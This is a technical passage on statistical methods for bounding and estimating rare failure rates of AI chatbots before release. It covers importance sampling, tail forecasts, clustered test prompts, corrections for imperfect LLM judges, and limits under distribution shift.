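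### Testing failure-prone cases more often

In importance sampling, testers draw risky cases more often than they occur in the test distribution P, then give each one less weight. If they draw from another distribution S, a case x gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/S(x). Writing L(x) for its loss,

R = Σ P(x) L(x) = Σ S(x) · w(x) L(x).

The average of w(x)L(x) over cases drawn from S is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, provided S can produce every case that might fail. (Similar weights can correct for changes in traffic after release.)

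Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's prompts are about household chemicals, and it fails on 1% of these and on nothing else. Its failure rate is one in 100,000, and a random test of 10,000 prompts would find no failures about 90% of the time. Now suppose the testers draw 5,000 chemical prompts and 5,000 others. Chemical prompts make up half of the test instead of 0.1%, so each gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The testers would find about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of

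50 × 0.002/10,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The standard error is about 14% of the rate. Random prompts would need a sample of about five million for the same precision.

This works only because the testers knew where the failures were. Suppose the chatbot also fails on every prompt in a rare dialect that makes up 0.01% of traffic, which raises the true rate to 11 in 100,000. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 other prompts is in that dialect, in which case the estimate is still about 1 in 100,000. If one of them is, its weight of about 2 adds 20 in 100,000, and the estimate is nearly twice the true rate. The estimate would be right on average over many runs of the test, but a release decision is based on one run.

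A valid upper bound has to allow for such a region. After 5,000 tests on prompts outside the chemical group with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate there is 0.06%, so the overall bound can't be much lower. A random test of 10,000 prompts with no failures would have given 0.03%. Concentrating on chemical prompts makes the estimate much better but the upper bound looser, unless the developer has separate evidence that the other prompts are safe.

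### A finite-sample bound for weighted results

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give an upper bound that holds for any sample size. They point out that binomial bounds such as Clopper–Pearson don't apply to weighted results. Instead, they draw a fraction m of the cases from a targeted distribution and the rest from P, which keeps every weight at or below B = 1/(1 − m). If Z̄ is the average weighted loss over n cases and V is its sample variance, the bound is

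U = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

(The printed theorem has the last term under the square root, but the proof gives this form.)

After a test with no failures, only the last term remains. With half the cases targeted and 95% confidence, that term is about 17/n, compared with 3/n for a direct test. Certifying a limit of one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million cases.

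The method is more useful when failures are common enough to measure and lie in a small region that the testers can find. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for direct testing. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language account of the same work, stresses that the guarantee depends on a realistic simulator and the right distribution of operating conditions.

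Testers also need to know how likely each case is under both distributions. Nobody knows this for individual user prompts, although a developer can measure the traffic share of a broad category.

### The five-nines study

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million random cases. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number needed by learning which cases tend to fail.

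They used nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. Because they chose every version with equal probability, they knew P exactly. They tested three fairly small models, took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, and counted a wrong majority answer as a failure.

The failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In two other examples, with different models, a single value in each accounted for 81% and 86% of failures.

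Kim and colleagues found these values with the cross-entropy method. They drew problems, recorded which ones failed, made the values in those problems more likely, and repeated this for ten rounds. They then mixed in some of the original distribution to cap the weights, and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling.

For most combinations of model and template, the method needed less than half as many cases as random sampling to get an equally narrow interval. The largest reduction was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 votes per problem. With four votes on the same template, the method needed almost as many cases as random sampling, because more of the failures were random errors spread over many problems.

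These results are estimates, not finite-sample guarantees. The intervals use a normal approximation, which Kim and colleagues checked by repeating each procedure on 100 sample sets. They report only settings where the intervals contained the reference failure rate about 99% of the time, as intended. A developer testing a new system has no reference rate, so they can't select settings this way.

They also left out combinations with too few failures for a reliable estimate. When a model had no failures, they reported an exact binomial bound of 0.00053%, which corresponds to a million draws. Importance sampling did not help in this case, which matters most for certifying a very safe system.

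Another approach splits a rare event into more common steps. If one prompt in ten passes a mild threshold, one in ten of those passes a stricter one, and so on for six steps, then one prompt in a million passes them all. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to estimate how often models write excessively long answers. At each step, they made new prompts by altering those that had passed the previous threshold.

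They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and their method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' internals. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution over token strings, and warn against reading the probabilities as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. The altered prompts also aren't independent, so exact binomial bounds don't apply.

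### Extrapolating from near-failures

A prompt that gets a safe answer in a test may still get a harmful one if the model answers it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this risk by the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a test in which every answer was safe gives an elicitation probability for each prompt, and the highest ones may indicate what a larger set of prompts would contain.

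1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the score that one prompt in n would exceed.

Suppose the line implies that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Because the line is straight, −ln p falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in rarity, so one prompt in a million would have an elicitation probability of at least 5%.

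Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

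Most of these experiments predicted the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test contained and included no uncertainty estimates.

The straight line is an assumption about the tail. In extreme value theory, the highest values from a distribution approach one of three patterns under fairly general conditions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. But a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.01% of traffic, and the scores of other prompts may not show how the model behaves on that group.

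Without the assumption, testing 1,000 random prompts shows with 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of all prompts have a higher elicitation probability than the highest in the test. Ten million queries could include 30,000 such prompts, each with an elicitation probability as high as 100%.

Later tests of such forecasts have had mixed results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, predicted the worst case well on 7,725 paraphrased harmful questions. However, they used 30% of the questions to forecast the other 70%, so they hardly had to extrapolate. They also split the questions at random, so both parts would have contained paraphrases of the same original questions.

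*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found larger errors on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The paper forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

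They explain how a rare kind of prompt can cause such errors. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were unusually strong attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line described only the ordinary prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more precise elicitation probabilities in the forecasts, but this can't make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test.

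Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments, although they tested only the kinds of task they had trained the model on. A developer can use the forecast as a warning of future failures, but a reassuring forecast is weak grounds for release.

### Many answers to one prompt

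Testers can also study the different answers a model might give to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful questions. When they took the most likely token at each step, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with fewer samples by drawing answers from an altered, less safe version of the model. They weight each answer by how likely it is under the original model compared with the altered one. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) generates more continuations of partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event, so it doesn't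 need an altered model.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) aim for proven bounds in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues search for branches that are already harmful, count every continuation of them as harmful too, and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however poorly the search works.

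The search improves only the *lower* bound. In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, direct sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero. With the same computing budget, the search gave lower bounds of up to 6 in 10 million. The upper bound still came from Clopper–Pearson and was between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the sampling settings. A lower bound can prove that a model's failure rate exceeds a very strict limit, but deciding whether to release the model requires an upper bound.

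In principle, the same tree also gives an upper bound of 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers found to be harmless. This bound would be useful only if the search covered nearly all of the probability, which is impractical for long answers.

### From one prompt to users' prompts

Bounding the failure rate on one prompt does not bound it across users' prompts, even if other users ask nearly the same thing. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would answer one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully about once in a million times, but would answer a paraphrase of it harmfully 19% of the time.

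Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't solve this. Suppose testers draw 1,000 random prompts and know for certain that the model never fails on any of them. They can then conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of all prompts can cause failures, and the model might fail on those every time. The bound on the overall failure rate is therefore 0.3%, the same as if they had sampled one safe answer per prompt.

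*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a random prompt until one is unsafe. If the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, this takes 1/p answers on average. The bound is meant to be correct for at least a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%.

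The main difficulty is that many prompts produce no unsafe answer before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients outlive a study. Davidov and colleagues address it by deciding in advance, partly at random, how many answers to sample for each prompt, and by giving more weight to prompts that had a low chance of being sampled long enough.

The guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution of prompts, but its margin depends on the largest weight. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, a 90% target and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees that the prediction is correct for about 87% of prompts if no weight exceeds 1, but only about 72% if weights can be as large as 10. In an experiment with about 30 million answers from Llama 3.2 1B, labeled by an automatic toxicity classifier, the measured share of correct predictions was close to 90%.

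This can help a developer decide which prompts need extra checks. But even at exactly 90%, one prompt in ten may lead to an unsafe answer sooner than predicted, so the method can't certify a failure rate of one in a million. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so a developer can't pick the prompts with the highest predictions and assume that 90% of those predictions are correct.

### What each method assumes

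Every method needs correct labels. The table gives the other main assumptions.

| Method | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct random test | Upper bound on the failure rate | Independent prompts from the users' distribution |
| Importance sampling with a normal approximation | Estimate of the failure rate | Known weights, targeted draws that reach the main failure regions, and enough observed failures |
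| Importance sampling with a finite-sample bound | Upper bound on the failure rate | Known weights with a fixed maximum, and independent draws |
| Extreme-value forecast | Forecast of the worst prompt's elicitation probability | A straight tail, and a test set that includes every important kind of risky prompt |
| Search through possible answers | Lower bound on harm for one prompt | Access to token probabilities, and harmful text that stays harmful whatever follows |
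| Time to first unsafe answer | Lower bound that is correct for most prompts | Independent prompts from the users' distribution, and sampling limits set before seeing the answers |

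## What if test cases are related or the scoring is wrong?

Every bound so far relies on independent test cases and correct labels. A test can break both conditions without any sign in the results. Suppose the testers wrote 60 prompt templates in each language and made ten paraphrases of each. A language with no failures would still have 600 passes and a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.50%. But if the chatbot handles one paraphrase of a template safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so those nine passes add little evidence.

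### Sixty templates are not 600 prompts

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all ten paraphrases always pass or fail together. With m prompts per template, the variance of the observed failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

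For m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 600 prompts give an estimate about as precise as 600/5.5 ≈ 109 independent prompts would. Weak correlation also matters when clusters are large. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real benchmarks. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for clusters, which is a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large. On MGSM, which has the same math questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

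Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 600 prompts about 17% of the time, compared with 0.24% if the prompts were independent. The 95% bound after a clean run is 1.7%. Putting the effective size of 109 into the Clopper–Pearson formula would give 2.7%, but Kaur advises against this because the design effect describes only the variance, while the formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

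That figure depends on the shape of the Beta distribution and on ρ, and a clean test can't reveal ρ because every result is the same. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that, of the intervals they tried, only a Bayesian one based on a clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. They simulated the data from the same kind of model, so their result doesn't show how well the interval would work if the model were wrong.

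The distribution-free remedy is to treat each template as one case with a graded loss, equal to the share of its paraphrases that fail. If the templates are independent random draws and the paraphrases represent the wordings people use, the expected loss is the failure rate R. Any bound for graded losses then applies with n = 60. For a clean run it is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%,

nearly ten times the bound for 600 independent prompts. It is this high because it allows for ρ = 1. Certifying a 1% limit takes at least 299 templates in each language, however many paraphrases each has. Extra paraphrases can still help when something fails, since a template that fails on one wording in ten adds only 0.1 to the total loss.

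Translating prompts also creates clusters. If the testers had translated the same 600 prompts into all ten languages, each language would still have 600 independent draws, and the rule for the worst language would still hold because it doesn't require the groups to be independent. But the overall bound of 0.20% would be wrong, because it assumes 6,000 independent prompts. Treating each prompt and its translations as one case gives 600 cases with a total loss of 0.6, which raises the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on the overall rate to about 0.8%.

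### Repeated answers and new prompts

Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster. With n prompts and K answers to each, Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from randomness in the answers to each prompt. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third, and more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. In the Claude 2 test of 328 prompts with five answers each, one flagged prompt produced bad behaviour in about half of its answers, which Kaur reads as a sign that answers to the same prompt are correlated. The testers could have used the share of bad answers to each prompt as its loss, with n = 328.

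Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise. The test would then measure a model configured differently from the one users get.

### A fixed benchmark or questions like it?

In AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST calls accuracy on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of questions "generalized accuracy". Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from randomness in the model's answers, while uncertainty about generalized accuracy also comes from the random choice of questions. One run therefore gives the exact benchmark accuracy of a model that always answers the same way, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain.

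NIST compared methods for estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the usual standard error of a simple average gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. NIST's alternative is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. When its assumptions hold, the model gives similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals.

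The model can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. The tested systems averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the data task and more between attempts on the fallacies task. To get a more precise estimate, adding new questions would therefore help more on the data task, and repeating the same questions would help more on the fallacies task.

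*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a similar Bayesian approach to answers nested within questions and topics. Estimates for small groups also use data from the other groups, which makes them more stable when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation. But this pulls the estimates for unusually bad groups, which a worst-group rule is meant to detect, towards the average.

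These models are useful for describing performance and planning tests. They are less suited to setting a hard release limit, because after a test with no failures, the upper bound depends mostly on how much question difficulty is assumed to vary. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, but a test with almost no failures provides little data for doing so. Generalized accuracy also applies to questions like those in the benchmark, and users may ask different ones.

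### Tests that the developer has already used

Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of prompts in every language, so a test with 600 prompts per language finds about 30 failures in each. The developer adds a filter that blocks exactly those prompts and runs the same test again. The chatbot now passes all 600 prompts in every language, with a p-value of 0.24% for each. But long prompts rarely recur, so the failure rate for users is still about 5%. A more sensible patch would help users, but it would probably help more on the prompts the developer studied than on new ones.

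The guarantee fails because the binomial formula assumes that the developer fixed the system before drawing the sample. A correction like the one for choosing among settings works only if the list of versions doesn't depend on the results. Developers can keep to this by limiting what they learn. Suppose an independent tester reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer may submit up to five versions, stopping at the first pass. The second version can then depend only on the fact that the first one failed, so the whole sequence is in effect fixed in advance. Testing each version at 1% keeps the total error at 5%. With 600 prompts per language, a version then passes only if it has no failures at all. If the tester also reports the number of failures, or the failed prompts themselves, there are many more possible sequences and this correction is too small. (CRISP, the prompt-writing method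 in the Learn then Test experiments, limits its feedback for the same reason.)

Fresh prompts fully restore the guarantee if the developer freezes the system before anyone runs them. Held-back prompts do the same the first time they are used. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain collections of held-back prompts under controlled access, because developers can train on public test sets. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation programme with datasets that developers can't access. This keeps test questions out of training data, but a developer who submits many versions and sees every score can still adapt to the hidden questions.

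### From flags to failures

Automatic judges usually score large tests because people can't read every answer. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. Flags come from both kinds of answer, so

flag rate = sR + f(1 − R).

Solving for the failure rate gives

R = (flag rate − f)/(s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation, which comes from a 1978 method by Rogan and Gladen for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the method for language models, with s and f estimated from answers that people have also labelled.

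For an upper bound, the developer can ignore false alarms, because they only add flags. If the judge has sensitivity s and the true failure rate is R, the flag rate is at least sR, so R is at most the flag rate divided by s. If the judge catches 80% of failures, a 1% bound on the flag rate becomes a 1.25% bound on the failure rate. If the sensitivity might be below 80%, the bound on the failure rate is higher.

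Counting false alarms as failures is valid but can block a good system. With a failure rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the flag rate is 0.58%. A language would average 3.5 flags in 600 prompts and would exceed the release rule's limit of one failure about 86% of the time. A simple solution is for people to review every flag and count only confirmed failures. This takes little work and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't catch failures that were never flagged.

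### Uncertainty about the judge

The developer also has to estimate s, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 known failures. The developer can assign half of the 5% error level to the judge and half to the test. The lower bound on s at 97.5% confidence is 70.8%. For a language with no confirmed failures in 600 independent prompts, the 97.5% bound on the rate of confirmed failures is 0.61%, so

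R ≤ 0.61%/0.708 = 0.87%.

The language still meets the 1% limit. With one confirmed failure the bound is 1.31%, so the four languages with one failure no longer pass. If the 600 prompts came from 60 templates, the bound for a language with no failures would be 8.4%.

The correction can be meaningless when the judge's accuracy is estimated from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to a judge whose accuracy on one type of answer was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 calibration answers per experimental condition were too few to estimate the corrected rate precisely. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that the judge is as accurate on the test answers as on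 the calibration answers.

This assumption is hard to avoid when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 100,000 random answers to find 100 failures. To show that at most 1% of unflagged answers are failures the judge missed, people would have to label at least 299 of them at random, as many as in a test without a judge. Developers can instead collect failures from weaker models or deliberate attacks, but the judge may catch those more easily than the new system's failures.

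*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the model it grades. Accuracy here means s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge scored 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison of the two models, a correction that used the same calibration for both gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model before reusing a calibration.

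### A judge that misses more in some languages

A judge that misses more failures in one language makes that language look safer. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures in nine languages and 40% in the tenth, and the testers use the average of 85% for all ten. If the judge finds no failures in 600 prompts in the tenth language, the testers would calculate a bound of 0.50%/0.85 = 0.59%. The correct bound is 0.50%/0.40 = 1.25%, which is over the limit.

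The developer therefore needs a sensitivity estimate for each language. If the developer releases in all ten languages or none, each language's bound can still use the full 5% error level, split between judge and test as before. But finding 100 known failures in each of ten languages takes a lot of labelling.

Published checks are usually much smaller or pool the languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge safety in 12 South Asian languages and had people check 5% of the results. Agreement was about 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this score doesn't measure how many failures the judge missed in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on two models in ten languages and treated their disagreement rate as a result in its own right. *Challenges and Recommendations for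 LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to validate judges in every language they use and to report statistical confidence for each.

### When does a judge help?

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a release test. They use a small sample with human labels to estimate s and f, and a large sample that only the judge has labelled. If R equals the limit α, the flag rate is

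α′ = f + (s − f)α.

The system passes if its observed flag rate is below α′ by a sufficient margin. At 95% confidence the margin is

1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

where N is the number of judge-labelled answers, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and harmless answers in the human-labelled sample. The last two terms allow for uncertainty about the judge.

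Feng and colleagues also work out when this test is more likely to pass a safe system than a test that uses the human labels alone. With large samples, the condition is

(s − f)² > [ α²s(1 − s)/R + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / (R(1 − R)).

With a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 15%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate helps, because the left side of the inequality (0.72) is greater than the right side (0.54). If the false alarm rate is 10% instead, the judge doesn't help, because the left side falls to 0.64 and the right side rises to 0.76.

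They ran 1,000 trials per setting on simulated data, on two toxicity datasets (Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive) and on answers from the Alpaca-7B model in SafeRLHF. The rate of false certification stayed at about the intended 5%. The test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good, and worse when it was poor. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling s and f, usually did better than either. An idealised test given the exact values of s and f did best of all, so having to estimate the judge's accuracy removed much of its potential benefit.

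These experiments differ greatly from the chatbot's situation. The simulations used a 25% limit, and the classifier in one worked example had a failure rate of 41%. For the chatbot, with a 1% limit and a true rate of 0.1%, the condition requires a sensitivity above 99% even if the judge never raises a false alarm. If the judge catches every failure, its false alarm rate must still be below about 0.1%. These figures are rough because the condition relies on a normal approximation, but they suggest few judges would help.

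The same approximation weakens the guarantee. Feng and colleagues describe their error control as finite-sample, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow, and they acknowledge that the approximation may be imprecise for rare failures. If the human-labelled sample contains three failures and the judge catches all three, the estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the formula adds no margin for uncertainty in that estimate. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% lower bound on the sensitivity would be 37%. Feng and colleagues suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement. They also advise choosing the judge on separate data or correcting for the choice.

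*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, restricts s and f to plausible ranges and can estimate them separately for different kinds of answer. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The method achieves this by allowing some bias, which is reasonable for an estimate but risky for a release limit.

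### Certificates for the judge itself

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a judge's overall error rate using the same data that trained the judge. Reusing the data this way would ordinarily make the bound invalid. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for the reuse by adding a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned. The penalty works much like a Bonferroni correction, since a judge described in 80 bits is one of about 2^80 possible judges.

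Researchers fine-tuned five existing safety judges by adding very small sets of adjustable numbers. For one eight-billion-parameter judge, these numbers took only 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled answers, the certified upper bounds on the judges' error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, needed at least 800,000 bits and gave a bound of 100%.

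These certificates are too loose to correct a 1% limit. Each failure is either flagged or missed, so R is at most the flag rate plus the judge's error rate. With an error rate of 17%, that bound is at least 17%. Even a low overall error rate wouldn't guarantee good sensitivity, because if 1% of answers are failures, a judge that never flags anything is wrong only 1% of the time. The certificate also applies only while the model being judged, its settings and the prompts stay the same.

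## How far can the failure rate move after deployment?

The chatbot failed on six test prompts. If every user sent one of those six, and the chatbot answered as it did in the test, the failure rate would be 100%. The 0.20% upper bound would still be correct, because it applies to the test distribution P, from which the testers drew their prompts. Users' prompts come from the deployment distribution Q, and a bound under P doesn't limit the failure rate under Q unless something limits the difference between P and Q.

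### What can change

The mix of groups can change while the cases within each group stay the same. The chatbot's testers drew equally from ten languages, but English might supply 60% of real traffic. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a change on software that sorts users' requests by intent and acts only when it is confident enough. When they raised the share of requests outside the software's scope from about 6%, the level in their evaluation data, to 30%, only 75% of its actions were correct, against a target of at least 90%.

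The cases within a group can also change. Swahili speakers might start asking about a new medicine, or have much longer conversations than the testers did. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and now advises that evaluations match real use in length as well as content. Even careful attempts to reproduce a distribution can fail. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites researchers who built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Error rates on the new sets were 50% to 100% higher.

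The correct answers can change even when the prompts stay the same. If a regulator withdraws a medicine, advice that graders passed last month becomes harmful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this concept shift, and uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs, such as using a vision model at night after training it on daytime images. Concept shift is harder to handle because it can't be detected from the inputs. Under a severe concept shift, Priye and colleagues' software declined every request after they recalibrated it on fresh labels.

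Finally, the developer can change the system by updating the model, its instructions or a filter. The bound then applies only to the old system. If the old and new systems get different verdicts on at most a fraction d of cases, the failure rate can rise by at most d, but the developer would need another test to establish d. The limits below assume that the system does not change.

### Three limits on the difference

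Let R_P and R_Q be the failure rates under P and Q. Each of the following limits turns the chatbot's 0.20% bound on R_P into a bound on R_Q. The confidence is still 95% if the assumption about Q is true.

One option is to limit the importance weights. The weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how much likelier case x is in deployment than in the test. If no weight exceeds B, then

R_Q = Σ Q(x) L(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) L(x) ≤ B × R_P,

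where L(x) is the loss on case x. With B = 10, the chatbot's failure rate can be up to 2%, which happens if every failing prompt becomes ten times as common. The p/ε bound for unlisted groups is a special case, because sending all traffic to a group with share ε gives each of its cases a weight of 1/ε.

The weight limit requires every case that can occur in deployment to have been possible in the test. A prompt about an event that happened after the test has an infinite weight, and so does an old prompt whose correct answer has changed to one that was impossible before.

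The total variation distance (TV) allows for new cases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

For pass/fail scores, "the chatbot fails" is one of these events, so

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q).

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves the same inequality for any loss between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.05, the chatbot's failure rate can be up to 5.2%, because 5% of the traffic has been swapped for other cases and the chatbot might fail on all of them. A better test result would lower this limit only slightly, to 5.05% with no failures in 6,000 prompts.

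*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this inequality to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. It notes that if the original guarantee is an average over calibration samples, the shifted guarantee is only an average too. The chatbot's bound applies to the particular sample drawn, so the 5.2% limit does too.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from Q to P is the average logarithm of the weight over deployment cases:

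KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

To turn this into a limit on the failure rate, put all cases into two classes, failures and passes. Merging cases can only average out the differences between P and Q, so the divergence between the two classes is no larger than the original one. (This is the data processing inequality, which Cauchois and colleagues use to protect prediction sets against shift.) Therefore

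R_Q ln(R_Q/R_P) + (1 − R_Q) ln((1 − R_Q)/(1 − R_P)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

If R_P is 0.20% and the divergence is 0.1, the largest R_Q that satisfies this is about 4.6%, where the two terms are about 0.143 and −0.043. A lower R_P would give a lower limit, so using the upper bound on R_P in the formula is safe.

| Assumption about Q | Limit on the chatbot's failure rate | Largest value that keeps the limit within 1% |
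|---|---|---|
| Weights of at most 10 | 2.0% | 5 |
| TV distance of at most 0.05 | 5.2% | 0.008 |
| KL divergence of at most 0.1 | 4.6% | 0.008 |

When failures are rare, even a small distance can allow a large relative increase in the failure rate. A KL divergence of 0.0001 allows a failure rate of one in a million to rise about 38-fold, and a TV distance of 0.0001 allows it to rise about 100-fold. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result about forecasts of the riskiest prompt among N. If two in N deployment prompts come from a new and riskier kind, the forecast can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even though the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as N grows.

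### Why these distances are seldom known

Before release, the developer has no cases from Q. Data from a similar product can suggest how much traffic tends to change, but the next change could be larger. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of a suitable limit a longstanding problem. Outside evaluators have even less data, because real user conversations are private and, as OpenAI notes, laboratories usually can't share them.

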